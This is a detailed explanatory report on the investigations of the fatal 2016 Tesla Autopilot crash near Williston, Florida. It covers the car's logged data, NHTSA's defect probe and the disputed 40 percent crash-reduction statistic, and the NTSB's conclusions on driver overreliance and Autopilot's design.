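# The investigation of the 2016 Tesla Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida

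## May 2016: the crash and what the car recorded

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Canton, Ohio, died when his Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a truck on US Highway 27A, a few miles west of Williston, Florida. The car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance features that can hold a car's speed and keep it in its lane. Two US agencies investigated the crash. One closed its inquiry without finding a defect in the car, while the other concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed to Brown's overreliance on it.

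The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the fullest account of the crash in its final report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the sun was high behind the car. Brown was heading east at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. A tractor with a 53-foot refrigerated trailer, coming the other way, was turning left across the two eastbound lanes toward a side road. Neither Brown nor the car's systems braked or steered to avoid the truck. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed beneath it, and the impact tore off the roof. The car continued for about 910 feet, went through a drainage culvert and two wire fences, broke a utility pole and came to rest in a front yard. The truck driver was unhurt, and the Florida Highway Patrol later cited him for failing to yield.

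Tesla reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards and can compel recalls. NHTSA opened a defect investigation on June 28, 2016. The NTSB learned of the crash through that investigation and sent its own team on July 13. The NTSB is an independent agency that determines the probable cause of accidents without assigning legal fault. It issues recommendations but has no power to enforce them.

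### A car that needed a driver

Both agencies use a scale from SAE International, an engineering society, that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Autopilot was Level 2, which means that the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. The system monitors the road only from Level 3 upward. *NTSB Faults Trucker and Motorist in Fatal Tesla Crash* (Cullen, 2017) called the collision the first fatal crash of an autonomous car in the United States, but the car was not autonomous in the engineers' sense. When the crash became news in 2016, Tesla said that Autopilot "does not allow the driver to abdicate responsibility" (Fortune, 2017).

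Brown was using Autopilot, which combined two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC), which counts as Level 1 by itself, uses a forward camera and a radar to hold the driver's chosen speed and to slow down for a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Autosteer detects the lane markings and steers to keep the car between them. The driver can switch it on only when TACC is already running. Neither feature could reliably identify a vehicle crossing from the side, a weakness common to driver-assistance systems of the time.

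Engineers call the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work its operational design domain, or ODD. An ODD can cover the type of road, the speed range, the weather, the light and the state of the lane markings. Limited-access roads are an obvious choice for a system that cannot handle crossing traffic, because vehicles enter and leave them only by ramps. A manufacturer can program the feature not to switch on outside its ODD, or it can describe the ODD to drivers and leave the decision to them, and Tesla did some of both.

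### Limits in the software and limits in the manual

Brown's car was running version 7.1 of Tesla's firmware, which it had received over the air in April 2016. The NTSB divides that version's restrictions on Autopilot into hard constraints, which the software imposed, and soft constraints, which Tesla only stated.

Autopilot enforced fairly few restrictions. It would not start unless the driver had fastened the seat belt, and Autosteer needed lane markings that it could detect. TACC's maximum speed depended on the road. Where the car could not establish the speed limit, the maximum was 45 mph, and the display showed "Driving on a Restricted Road." A driver could exceed 45 mph by pressing the accelerator, but the car slowed down again once he released it. The software also checked for signs that the driver was watching the road and ready to act. If it detected none for long enough, it began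 a series of warnings that could end with the car stopping itself.

The remaining restrictions were advice to the driver. In the owner's manual, Tesla described TACC as intended mainly for dry, straight roads such as highways and freeways, and warned against using it on city streets. Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver." Another passage in the manual is narrower, referring to freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps, so a careful reader could have been unsure whether an ordinary highway qualified. The instruction about hands was unambiguous: "You must keep your hands on the steering wheel at all times." A reminder to do so also appeared on the screen every time a driver activated Autosteer, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of the defect investigation.

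Brown's route that afternoon shows the difference between the two kinds of limit. He had finished a job in Cedar Key and was driving toward Ocala, on his way to the next one in North Carolina. The first part of the trip followed State Road 24, which has two lanes and no center divider. The software therefore classed it as a "non-preferred" road and capped the car's speed at 5 mph over the posted limit of 60, but left Autopilot available. The NTSB found that Brown had his cruising speed set to 70 mph for close to 29 minutes on this road, although the cap would have kept the car to 65.

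At Bronson, Brown turned onto US-27A, which becomes a four-lane divided highway about a mile later. This was a "preferred" road, on which the software would have allowed up to 90 mph. He eventually chose 74 mph, 9 mph over the legal limit.

Neither road was a limited-access road. US-27A had intersections, business entrances and private driveways. A median separates a car from oncoming traffic, but a truck can still turn across the car's path through a gap in the median. The software's category of "preferred" road did not account for this. NHTSA noted that, for both TACC and Autosteer, the system "does not prevent operation on any road types." The restriction to roads with ramps would have ruled out the place where Brown died, but it existed only as an instruction to the driver.

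### The hands-on warnings

Autopilot had to work out from indirect signs whether anyone was paying attention. The main one was steering-wheel torque, the turning force that a driver's hands put on the wheel. NHTSA adds that use of the turn signal and of the stalk that sets the cruising speed counted as well. When these signs were missing, the warnings in version 7.1 went as follows (the messages come from the NTSB's description, the timings of the later steps from NHTSA's):

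1. After 1 to 5 minutes above 45 mph, the instrument panel showed the words "Hold Steering Wheel." The wait was shorter on an open road and longer behind another vehicle.
2. If the driver did not respond within 15 seconds, a chime sounded.
3. After another 10 seconds, a second and louder chime sounded.
4. A final message told the driver to put his hands on the wheel to maintain the set speed. If 5 seconds passed after the second chime without a response, the car slowed gradually in its lane, eventually to a full stop with the hazard lights flashing.

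At 45 mph or less, the car gave the first warning only on curves where sideways acceleration exceeded a set threshold.

A driver who did nothing had 30 seconds between the first message and the start of the slowdown. He could reset the sequence at any step by touching the wheel, and the weight of his hands was enough to register. Version 7.1 did not limit how many times he could do this, so a driver who briefly touched the wheel at every chime could keep Autopilot on for the whole length of the road.

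NHTSA lists road type among the factors that changed the timing of the warnings, but the NTSB wrote that road type made no difference in version 7.1. The NTSB is probably right about Brown's car, because it was describing that version specifically, while NHTSA was writing after a September 2016 update that tied the timing to road type.

### The 41-minute trip

The Model S had no standard crash recorder, but a memory card behind the dashboard display stored data on speed, steering angle, pedal use and the state of Autopilot. The car logged some of these every second and others whenever a value changed. Only Tesla could decode the files, and it gave the NTSB data on 53 variables covering 42 hours.

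The last trip began at 3:55 p.m. and lasted about 41 minutes, 37 of them on Autopilot. Twice, at about 4:19 and 4:30, the car slowed almost to a stop and Brown briefly drove it himself, which divided the Autopilot driving into three stretches. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), a reconstruction of the crash separate from the defect probe, gives figures for each stretch.

| Stretch | Road | Time on Autopilot | Distance | Visual warnings | First chimes | Hands detected for |
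|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | State Road 24 | 20 min 58 s | 21.1 miles | 4 | 3 | 14 s |
| Second | State Road 24 | 10 min 17 s | 11.3 miles | 3 | 3 | 9 s |
| Third | US-27A | 6 min 11 s | 6.7 miles | 0 | 0 | 3 s |

The NTSB found that the system detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time Autopilot was engaged. NHTSA counted ten times and 26 seconds, a minor difference. The system displayed seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to the first chime and none to the second.

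Brown responded to the warnings in much the same way each time. Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017), a summary of the NTSB's data report, describes the logged status changing to hands detected for one to three seconds after each of the six chimes. NHTSA puts his average response time to the first message at 16 seconds, and the chime sounded 15 seconds after that message. He seems to have ignored or missed the silent message, then briefly touched the wheel when he heard the chime. He was evidently awake on State Road 24 and knew how to clear a warning.

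This trip was not unusual for him. Over three drives that day he spent almost three and a half hours on Autopilot, and the system detected his hands on the wheel for 2 minutes 49 seconds of it, or 1.4 percent. He got 57 alerts, counting messages and chimes separately, and always responded before the sequence reached the second chime. According to Tesla, Autopilot had been on for 81 percent of the roughly 32,600 miles the car had covered since Autosteer became available on it in October 2015.

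In the third stretch, more than six minutes passed without a warning, which is puzzling. Brown's use of the speed stalk may partly explain it. For most of the first mile out of Bronson, the car was in its restricted-speed mode. When the divided highway began, Brown set the cruise speed to 65 mph, and over the next three minutes he raised it in steps to 74. If using the stalk counted as a sign of engagement, as NHTSA says, each adjustment would have delayed the next warning. The NTSB puts the longest period between alerts without detected hands at nearly 6 minutes, and the same rule might explain how this exceeded the 5-minute maximum. Time spent below 45 mph might also explain it.

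The change to 74 mph, at 4:34:21, was the last action of Brown's that the car recorded. The impact was 1 minute 51 seconds later, or about 2.3 miles away at that speed. Around the same time, the log shows another vehicle ahead, which had apparently just overtaken him, since it was going about 11 mph faster and soon drew out of range. TACC detected nothing in front of the car for the last minute and a half.

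The readings barely change from then on. In the final ten seconds, the speed stays between 73.9 and 74.1 mph, the brake is off, and the steering wheel is within one degree of straight. The load on the motors decreases over the last 9.7 seconds as the road starts to slope downhill. The log contains no sign of the truck until 4:36:12, when the fault codes begin.

### Hands, eyes and the wheel sensor

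When the NTSB released its evidence in June 2017, Fortune reported that Brown had "kept his hands off the wheel for extended periods of time." That is likely, but it is an inference from the torque the car measured on the steering wheel. The weight of a driver's hands is enough to register, so 25 seconds of detection in 37 minutes makes it unlikely that Brown was holding the wheel normally. The log is weaker evidence about any particular moment, because the sensor might miss a very light touch or two hands pulling equally in opposite directions.

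The steering-wheel torque record is even weaker evidence of where the driver was looking. Someone can watch the road closely with his hands in his lap, or rest a hand on the wheel while reading his phone, so the NTSB judged torque to be a poor stand-in for attention.

Early news reports said Brown was watching a film. The family's lawyer, Jack Landskroner, told Fortune that the NTSB's findings should put those reports to rest. Nothing that either agency found supports them, but neither agency could rule out distraction. NHTSA's investigator found no portable DVD player in the car. He found a laptop that had probably been in a mount by the front passenger seat, but the crash had wrecked it. The NTSB found no sign that any of Brown's devices had been in use, though damage to his phone and one laptop made those two examinations inconclusive. Brown's injuries indicated that his head was turned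 to the right when the car struck the trailer, but NHTSA's investigator drew no conclusion from this about how attentive he had been.

A large truck crossed in front of the driver in daylight, in plain view for several seconds, and he neither braked nor steered. This is the best evidence that he was not watching the road, stronger than the data from the wheel sensor.

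## June 2016 to 2019: NHTSA's defect probe and the disputed 40 percent figure

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened its probe, numbered PE16-007, on June 28, 2016. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the one-page opening document, put the number of cars at about 25,000, all 2015 Model S sedans. Before closing the probe, the agency widened it to 43,781 cars, adding other model years and the Model X.

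Tesla wrote in *Misfortune* (2016), a blog post disputing a Fortune article, that it told NHTSA of the death on May 16 and first had access to the car's full logs on May 18. It published its first account of the crash on June 30, in a post that WRAL TechWire reprinted in full. According to Tesla, neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer "against a brightly lit sky." Tesla also wrote that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of Autopilot driving, compared with one every 94 million miles for all US vehicles.

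That comparison is very weak evidence. With only one death, the true rate could plausibly have been anything from one death in about 23 million miles to one in about 5 billion. The national figure also covers every kind of road and vehicle, while Tesla told its drivers to use Autosteer only on highways.

### Why the car did not brake

The Model S had automatic emergency braking (AEB), which works whether or not Autopilot is on. AEB first warns the driver of an imminent collision. If the driver brakes too gently, it adds force, and if the driver does nothing, it brakes by itself. The NTSB found that Brown had left AEB switched on, but it neither warned him nor braked.

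NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), explains why the car did not brake. It would brake by itself only if its camera and radar both detected a threat. The camera relied on a chip from the supplier Mobileye, which classified objects using a large set of images of the rears of vehicles and did not treat the side of a trailer as a target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, but the truck was moving across its path. Either failure alone would have been enough to prevent braking.

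Engineers accept such gaps because a car that brakes hard for a harmless object is dangerous too. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking, SiliconANGLE reported. A high trailer with open space beneath it might well look like a sign to a radar. NHTSA did not mention road signs, but it wrote that the classification software was meant to avoid false alarms.

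If NHTSA's explanation is right, the bright sky mattered less than Tesla's account suggested, because the camera system had not been trained to recognize the side of a trailer as a target in any light. The sun was also behind the car.

To check whether other cars did better, NHTSA then compared a 2015 Model S with a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a test track. The rear-end tests used a vehicle ahead that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. NHTSA ran the tests with a human driving, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both cruise control and lane centering on. The two cars avoided a collision in most of the rear-end tests, and cruise control usually braked hard enough that automatic emergency braking didn't need to activate. Neither car responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed its path or turned left in front of it.

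An industry research project sponsored by NHTSA reported in 2011 that automatic braking systems could not reliably handle crossing traffic, because the target is in view so briefly that the system usually recognizes it "very late or not at all." To see whether the technology had improved, NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers. None said that its automatic emergency braking systems through model year 2016 were designed to brake for a crossing vehicle.

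Tesla's AEB was therefore about as good as its competitors'. That reasonably answers whether the braking system was defective, but not whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic. In the same report, NHTSA said designers of Level 2 systems should consider restricting their use on unsuitable roads, but it did not fault Autopilot for lacking such a restriction.

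### Foreseeable misuse

A car can work as designed and still have a safety defect under US law. NHTSA cited a 1975 appeals court decision, *United States v. General Motors*, for the rule that an unreasonable risk from owners' abuse of a vehicle may be a defect if the abuse is reasonably foreseeable. The agency therefore had to consider whether Tesla could have expected drivers to stop watching the road, and whether the company had done enough to address that risk.

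NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds, and inferred that he had been distracted for at least that long. In a General Motors study of drivers using systems similar to Autopilot, most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. NHTSA called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable." Most of the other Tesla crashes it reviewed had developed within three or four seconds, leaving even an attentive driver little time to react.

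The outcome then depended on Tesla's safeguards against misuse. NHTSA ordered the company to explain what misuse it had considered while developing Autopilot. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep, became incapacitated, got confused about whether Autosteer was on, or used it in the wrong places. NHTSA accepted that Tesla had tested solutions and built them into the product, and concluded that they appeared to have "addressed the unreasonable risk to safety."

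This is the weakest part of the closing report. NHTSA gave no results from Tesla's tests and no measure of how well the hands-on warnings kept drivers attentive. It also did not discuss how Brown cleared each warning with a brief touch of the wheel, which suggests that the warnings did not work very well on him. In a footnote, NHTSA wrote that manufacturers have to "design with the inattentive driver in mind," because drivers do not always read the manual. It is hard to see how the agency applied that standard here. The NTSB later judged the driver monitoring inadequate, and in a much later probe NHTSA itself found Autopilot's controls and warnings insufficient in certain circumstances.

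NHTSA also gave Tesla credit for changes it had made since the crash. On September 23, 2016, Tesla sent its cars version 8 of the firmware, which shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel. The NTSB gives the new timings for "preferred" roads:

- Above 45 mph, the first warning came after 2 minutes on an open road and after 3 minutes behind another vehicle. In version 7.1, the wait could be as long as 5 minutes.
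- Between 8 and 45 mph, it came after 10 minutes.
- Below 8 mph, there was no warning.

The update also disabled Autosteer after three warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. NHTSA called this a "strike out" and described it as a response to drivers who did not react adequately to the alerts.

The penalty might have made a difference to Brown. He let three warnings escalate to a chime in the first 21 minutes of Autopilot driving on his last trip. If he had driven the same way with version 8, he would probably have lost Autosteer while still on State Road 24, and the lockout would have lasted the rest of the trip. But he might have responded to the warnings sooner if he had known about the penalty.

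NHTSA closed the probe on January 19, 2017, having found no defect in the design or performance of AEB or Autopilot and no incident in which either failed to work as designed. It added that closing the case "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists," and reserved the right to act later. News coverage was less careful. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes* (2017) based its headline on a statistic near the end of the closing report, and Fortune (2017) reported that the agency had found data supporting Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents.

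### How NHTSA got to 40 percent

The statistic compared how often Teslas crashed before and after they received Autosteer. Many of the cars had the necessary hardware when Tesla sold them and got the software later, over the air. For each period, NHTSA divided the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed by the number of miles driven, known as exposure mileage. It wrote that the crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation."

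NHTSA published the two rates in a chart but did not give the crash counts or the mileages. They became public almost two years later:

| Period | Airbag crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Autosteer | 86 | 64.8 million | 1.33 |
| After Autosteer | 192 | 235.9 million | 0.81 |

The second rate is 39 percent lower than the first. If the counts and mileages were right, the drop would be too large to attribute to chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 21 to 52 percent.

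Even so, the figure would not have measured the safety of Autopilot. NHTSA acknowledged in a footnote that the mileage included all the miles the cars had driven in each period, with or without Autopilot. A car that had received Autosteer counted as an "after" car even if its owner never switched it on.

### The lawsuit and the missing miles

Quality Control Systems Corp. (QCS), a small data analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued in June, after the agency missed its own deadline for a reply. NHTSA then refused the request, saying that releasing the data was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm." After the court issued an opinion against the agency, the government handed over the data on November 27, 2018.

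Quality Control Systems Corp. published its analysis the following February as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The problem began with Tesla's answer to NHTSA's information request, a nine-page letter dated July 8, 2016. Fortune's *Highway Safety Agency Puts Questions to Tesla Over Autopilot Crash* (2016) described the request. NHTSA had asked for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla apparently supplied two odometer readings instead, the last before installation and the first after it.

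When the two readings are equal, the mileage at installation is known. When they differ, some miles belong to neither period. Suppose that a car's last reading before installation was 2,000 miles, its next was 9,000, and its final one was 15,000. NHTSA would have counted 2,000 miles as "before" and 6,000 as "after," and ignored the 7,000 in between. For many cars, one or both readings were missing altogether. QCS sorted the fleet accordingly:

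| Installation readings | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, equal | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the one after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

(Another 135 cars with various other gaps in their data make almost no difference.)

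The bottom two rows show 18 crashes but no miles "before" Autosteer. NHTSA seems to have assumed that the cars with neither reading left the factory with Autosteer, which cannot be true of the three that crashed before getting it. Many of the 14,260 cars with only a later reading must have been driven some distance without Autosteer, but NHTSA entered that distance as zero. Counting the crashes but not the miles makes the "before" crash rate too high, which exaggerates any improvement.

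The two groups with some "before" miles had 68 crashes in 64.7 million miles before Autosteer and 109 in 116.1 million miles after. In these groups alone, the crash rate fell by about 11 percent, compared with 39 percent when all groups are included.

There is still the gap in the second group to deal with. Quality Control Systems Corp. reported that it was 2.6 times as large as that group's entire "before" mileage, which makes it about 58.5 million miles. No one outside Tesla could say how many of those miles the cars drove before getting Autosteer, and the result depends almost entirely on the answer:

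| Share of the gap counted as "before" | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 0.62 | 41 percent fall |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.75 | 4 percent rise |
| All | 0.55 | 0.94 | 70 percent rise |

The two crash rates are equal when about 47 percent of the gap counts as "before." Shares near 0 or 100 percent are unlikely, since they would require nearly every car to have received the software right at one end of its gap. But there is no good reason to prefer 40 percent, which gives a fall in the crash rate, over 60 percent, which gives a rise, so the data do not determine whether the rate went up or down.

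QCS found that most of the gap in the mileage records came from cars with very few recorded "before" miles, and concluded that NHTSA had undercounted the "before" period more severely than the "after" period. The pattern supports that conclusion but doesn't show when in the gap the installation happened. QCS called the 40 percent reduction an artifact of how the agency had treated missing data. "Unsupported" would be a safer description, because a reduction of that size is still just about possible.

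### The 59 percent rise

The 5,714 cars in the top row of QCS's table have complete mileage, so the gap does not affect them. Their crash rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles after Autosteer, an increase of 59 percent. QCS also fitted a statistical model that accounted for each car's mileage, in which the odds of an airbag crash were about 2.4 times as high after installation.

This figure is not a reliable replacement for NHTSA's. It covers only 13 percent of the fleet, and nothing indicates why those cars had complete records when others did not. QCS wrote that it was "not in a position to judge the trustworthiness of the data." In its model, oddly, cars that had driven more miles were less likely to have crashed. This may be because crashed cars spend time off the road for repairs and so accumulate fewer miles, but QCS acknowledged that the data might be too inaccurate.

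Another problem probably exaggerates the rise. NHTSA had asked only about cars that eventually got Autopilot, so the data excluded cars destroyed in crashes before the software was available but included cars destroyed afterwards. Of the 86 cars that crashed before getting Autosteer, 83 later returned to the road, a surprisingly high share for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag. The data are presumably missing an unknown number of pre-Autosteer crashes.

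Other safety features could have skewed the comparison in the opposite direction. Tesla had switched on AEB and forward collision warning before it released Autosteer, so some of the "before" miles came from cars without these features, which could themselves have caused a fall in the crash rate. NHTSA could have checked for this by looking at the same models without Autopilot over the same years, but it did not ask Tesla for data on those cars.

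Quality Control Systems Corp. cited a separate 2018 study of insurance records by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group. The study found that Model S cars with Autopilot enabled had 13 percent fewer collision claims, but it found no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. These results are modest evidence of a benefit, and the 13 percent reduction is much smaller than the disputed 40 percent.

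### What became of the figure

Musk tweeted NHTSA's sentence on the day the agency published it. Tesla used it again in March 2018, after Walter Huang died in California in a Model X running on Autopilot. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the company said the US government had found that the first version of Autopilot reduced crash rates "by as much as 40 percent." NHTSA had compared cars before and after an installation, and Tesla presented the difference as an effect of the system.

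NHTSA corrected the claim on May 2, 2018. It described its work as a "cursory comparison" that did not check whether drivers were using Autosteer when they crashed and did not measure how well the feature worked. The agency said it had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which could have been a reason to investigate further. Tesla declined to comment.

A quick check for warning signs is sensible in a defect investigation and does not need the precision of a proper study. But in this one, the missing miles inflated the "before" rate, which would have tended to hide the increase NHTSA was looking for.

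When QCS published its analysis, Tesla replied that QCS had "dismissed" the data from all but 5,714 cars. Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* includes Tesla's full reply and a response from Randy Whitfield, the president of QCS, who said, "We dismissed nothing." Whitfield had the stronger argument. The 59 percent figure is based only on those 5,714 cars, but the case against NHTSA's calculation is based on an accounting of all 43,781.

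Tesla also pointed out that the cars in QCS's analysis accounted for only about 0.5 percent of the miles its fleet had driven by 2019, and it cited its own newer statistics. Insurance Journal reported that these showed one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.6 million with it off in the last quarter of 2018. These figures do separate driving with Autopilot from driving without it. But people use Autopilot mainly on highways, where cars travel many more miles between crashes whoever is driving, so the comparison is weak evidence of Autopilot's own effect on safety. Neither of Tesla's points affects whether NHTSA's 2017 calculation was sound.

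NHTSA said only that it was reviewing the analysis "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. It does not seem to have published a fuller reply. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Insurance Journal that an overworked agency had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone intended. In April 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla for crash statistics with Autopilot active and inactive, broken down by type of road.

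## September 2017: what the NTSB concluded and why

The NTSB adopted its final report on September 12, 2017, almost eight months after NHTSA closed its probe. It agreed with NHTSA that Autopilot had operated as designed, but judged the design inadequate because it allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods and to use Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

### A late start

The NTSB sent its team to Florida 67 days after the crash, and by then some of the evidence was gone. The truck's tractor was back in service, and investigators never examined it. Someone had moved it the day after the crash, which made some of the engine computer's data on the crash unavailable. The trailer was in a salvage yard. The truck driver refused to give an interview, though his lawyer supplied some documents. The team still decided it could reconstruct the crash.

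The NTSB depended on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's data, though Tesla was also a formal party to the investigation. Federal rules do not require carmakers to install a standard crash recorder, but carmakers that install one must make a tool for reading it available. Even a standard recorder would have been of limited use, because the 15 data items in the rules do not show whether the driver or the car was in control.

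The NTSB concluded that no one could analyze or verify this kind of data without the manufacturer's involvement. Nothing in its report suggests that Tesla's figures were wrong, and the lack of tire marks before impact fits the car's record of no braking. But investigators could not independently check that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, and much of their argument about driver engagement depends on that figure.

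### The probable cause

The NTSB attributed the crash to both drivers. The truck driver failed to yield the right of way, and Brown did not react to the truck because of "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation." The NTSB also found that Autopilot's operational design contributed to this overreliance by permitting Brown's "prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and his use of the system contrary to Tesla's guidance and warnings.

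This wording links the design to the crash only through Brown's overreliance. After a very similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, the NTSB was more direct and listed the design of Tesla's system as "contributing to the crash."

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt also went further than the written finding. The headline of Fortune's *Tesla’s Autopilot Played a ‘Major Role’ in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017) came from his remarks on the day of the board's public meeting, when he also said that "system safeguards were lacking."

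### Enough time to react

US-27A is straight for several miles around the intersection, but it has a crest about 1,132 feet to the west, which limited how early the two drivers could see each other. A car going 74 mph covers about 108.5 feet per second, so the NTSB calculated the time available as follows:

1,132 feet ÷ 108.5 feet per second ≈ 10.4 seconds

The 10.4 seconds is a maximum. A driver who had been following the truck told investigators that the Tesla came over the crest before the truck began its turn, so Brown would at first have seen the truck in the opposite turn lane, not blocking his way. NHTSA more cautiously estimated that the truck was visible for at least seven seconds.

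Seven seconds would still have been enough time to stop. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 0.7 g, would have stopped from 74 mph in roughly 530 feet, which the car covered in its last five seconds. Brown might have avoided the crash just by slowing down. The car hit the truck about 45 feet behind its front end, with some 26 feet of trailer still to pass, so it might have missed the trailer if it had arrived a second or two later.

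The truck driver could also see 1,132 feet, and he had the legal duty to wait. Highway engineers' guidelines recommend that a truck turning left have a view of 842 feet on a road designed for 70 mph, which allows 8.2 seconds for the turn. At Brown's speed, a car covers about 890 feet in that time, so the truck driver still had enough time to judge the gap despite Brown's speeding. The road layout was also no reason to hurry, because the opening in the median had room for his whole 72-foot truck.

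### Other possible causes

Paramedics drew the truck driver's blood about an hour and a half after the crash. It contained 3.1 nanograms per milliliter of THC, the active ingredient in marijuana. In a study the NTSB cited, six volunteers averaged a peak of 84 nanograms shortly after they started smoking and 1.2 nanograms three hours later, so the driver could have smoked earlier that afternoon. But regular users can still have up to 2 nanograms after a week without the drug, and investigators did not know when or how he had taken it. Police officers and first responders dealt with him for more than 90 minutes and saw no signs of impairment. The NTSB concluded that it could not determine whether marijuana had impaired him.

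The NTSB ruled out the driver's phone as a factor. He had 15 phone conversations while driving that day, but the last ended 25 minutes before the crash.

The NTSB found no evidence that either driver was tired. For the truck driver, this finding is based partly on his own logbook, which shows him sleeping from midnight to 8 a.m. The logbook is weak evidence by itself, because officials had found violations of working-hours rules in 11 of his 18 roadside inspections, but investigators compared it with his phone records.

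Neither vehicle had a mechanical problem that would have affected its handling or braking, and traffic at the intersection was too light to warrant a signal. Side guards on the trailer might have kept a slower car from sliding underneath, but US rules did not require them, and engineers typically test such guards at 35 mph. A car going 74 mph has about four and a half times as much energy as one going 35 mph. The NTSB thought it unlikely that guards would have made Brown's injuries much less severe.

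### The unexplained inattention

The NTSB found that Brown was not attentive to driving but could not determine why. Tests for alcohol and other drugs were negative. His sister reported receiving a text from him at 4:03 p.m., about eight minutes into the drive, but investigators could not match it to a device. His phone records show no calls or texts near the time of the crash.

This seems to conflict with the probable cause, which attributes his inattention to overreliance on Autopilot. Both can be true if overreliance explains why he felt able to look away and only what he was looking at is unknown. But the NTSB inferred the overreliance from his earlier driving. People in ordinary cars also look away for too long, and Brown might have done so that afternoon without Autopilot. The inference is still reasonable, because a driver who has to steer at 74 mph gets a strong reminder to look up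 when the car starts to drift.

In *Driver error or designer error*, a human-factors paper about this crash, Banks, Plant and Stanton object that accident investigators often blame "human error" without asking why the error happened. They use the Perceptual Cycle Model, in which people's expectations guide what they look for, and what they find changes their expectations. The model suggests how a careful driver could come to rely too much on Autopilot. By Tesla's figures, Brown's car had covered about 26,000 miles on Autopilot, and every uneventful mile would have given him less reason to expect that he would have to step in.

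### Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic

The NTSB argued that a system that cannot detect crossing traffic should not switch on at all on roads that have it. The car had the information to enforce this restriction, because it determined the type of road and the speed limit from GPS, commercial map data and speed signs read by its camera. It used that information to cap the cruising speed, but not to block Autopilot. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, had told regulators in November 2016 that driving automation should "self-enforce" its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to work in).

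NHTSA's September 2016 policy on automated vehicles applied the idea of an ODD mainly to Levels 3 to 5. The NTSB replied that the idea mattered just as much for Level 2 systems, because they have more limitations.

The argument for restricting Autopilot depends on evidence that drivers will not stay attentive while using it. At Level 2, detecting a crossing truck is the driver's job. With an attentive driver, Autopilot on US-27A would have been no more dangerous than ordinary cruise control, which can't detect crossing traffic either and is routinely used on rural highways. But cruise control leaves the steering to the driver, who has to look at the road to do it.

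Brown may also have been within Autopilot's ODD when he crashed, although the NTSB suggested otherwise. Sumwalt said that Tesla had let him use the system "outside of the environment for which it was designed," but NHTSA (2017) recorded a broader description from Tesla, which covered highways with a center divider and clear lane markings. The stretch of US-27A where Brown died fit that description, though State Road 24 did not. If this was Tesla's real ODD, a version of the NTSB's criticism still holds, because the ODD was too broad for a system that could not detect trucks turning through the median.

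Restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would probably have prevented this crash, since Brown would have had to steer. It would do less to prevent inattention in general. The NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles. Both happened on interstates, which are limited-access roads, and the NTSB blamed overreliance on automation in both.

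### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

The NTSB also objected to using steering-wheel torque to measure attention, because driving is mainly a visual task. It cited four papers from 1993 to 2010, three of them by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, to support the conclusion that people are bad at monitoring automation and at passive watching. A 2016 survey added evidence that drivers did not fully understand their cars' advanced systems.

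NTSB chair Homendy described a typical result in her March 2026 speech, *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*. In a 2001 study, air traffic controllers were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored the airspace than when they actively controlled it, especially in heavy traffic.

In 2017, there was less evidence from actual driving, and Virginia Tech and Volvo were still running long-term studies of people using Level 2 cars on public roads. Later research supports the NTSB's position. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Homendy cited, found that drivers learn a system's sequence of warnings and use the gaps for other activities. Brown, who briefly touched the wheel after each chime, seems to have behaved in much the same way.

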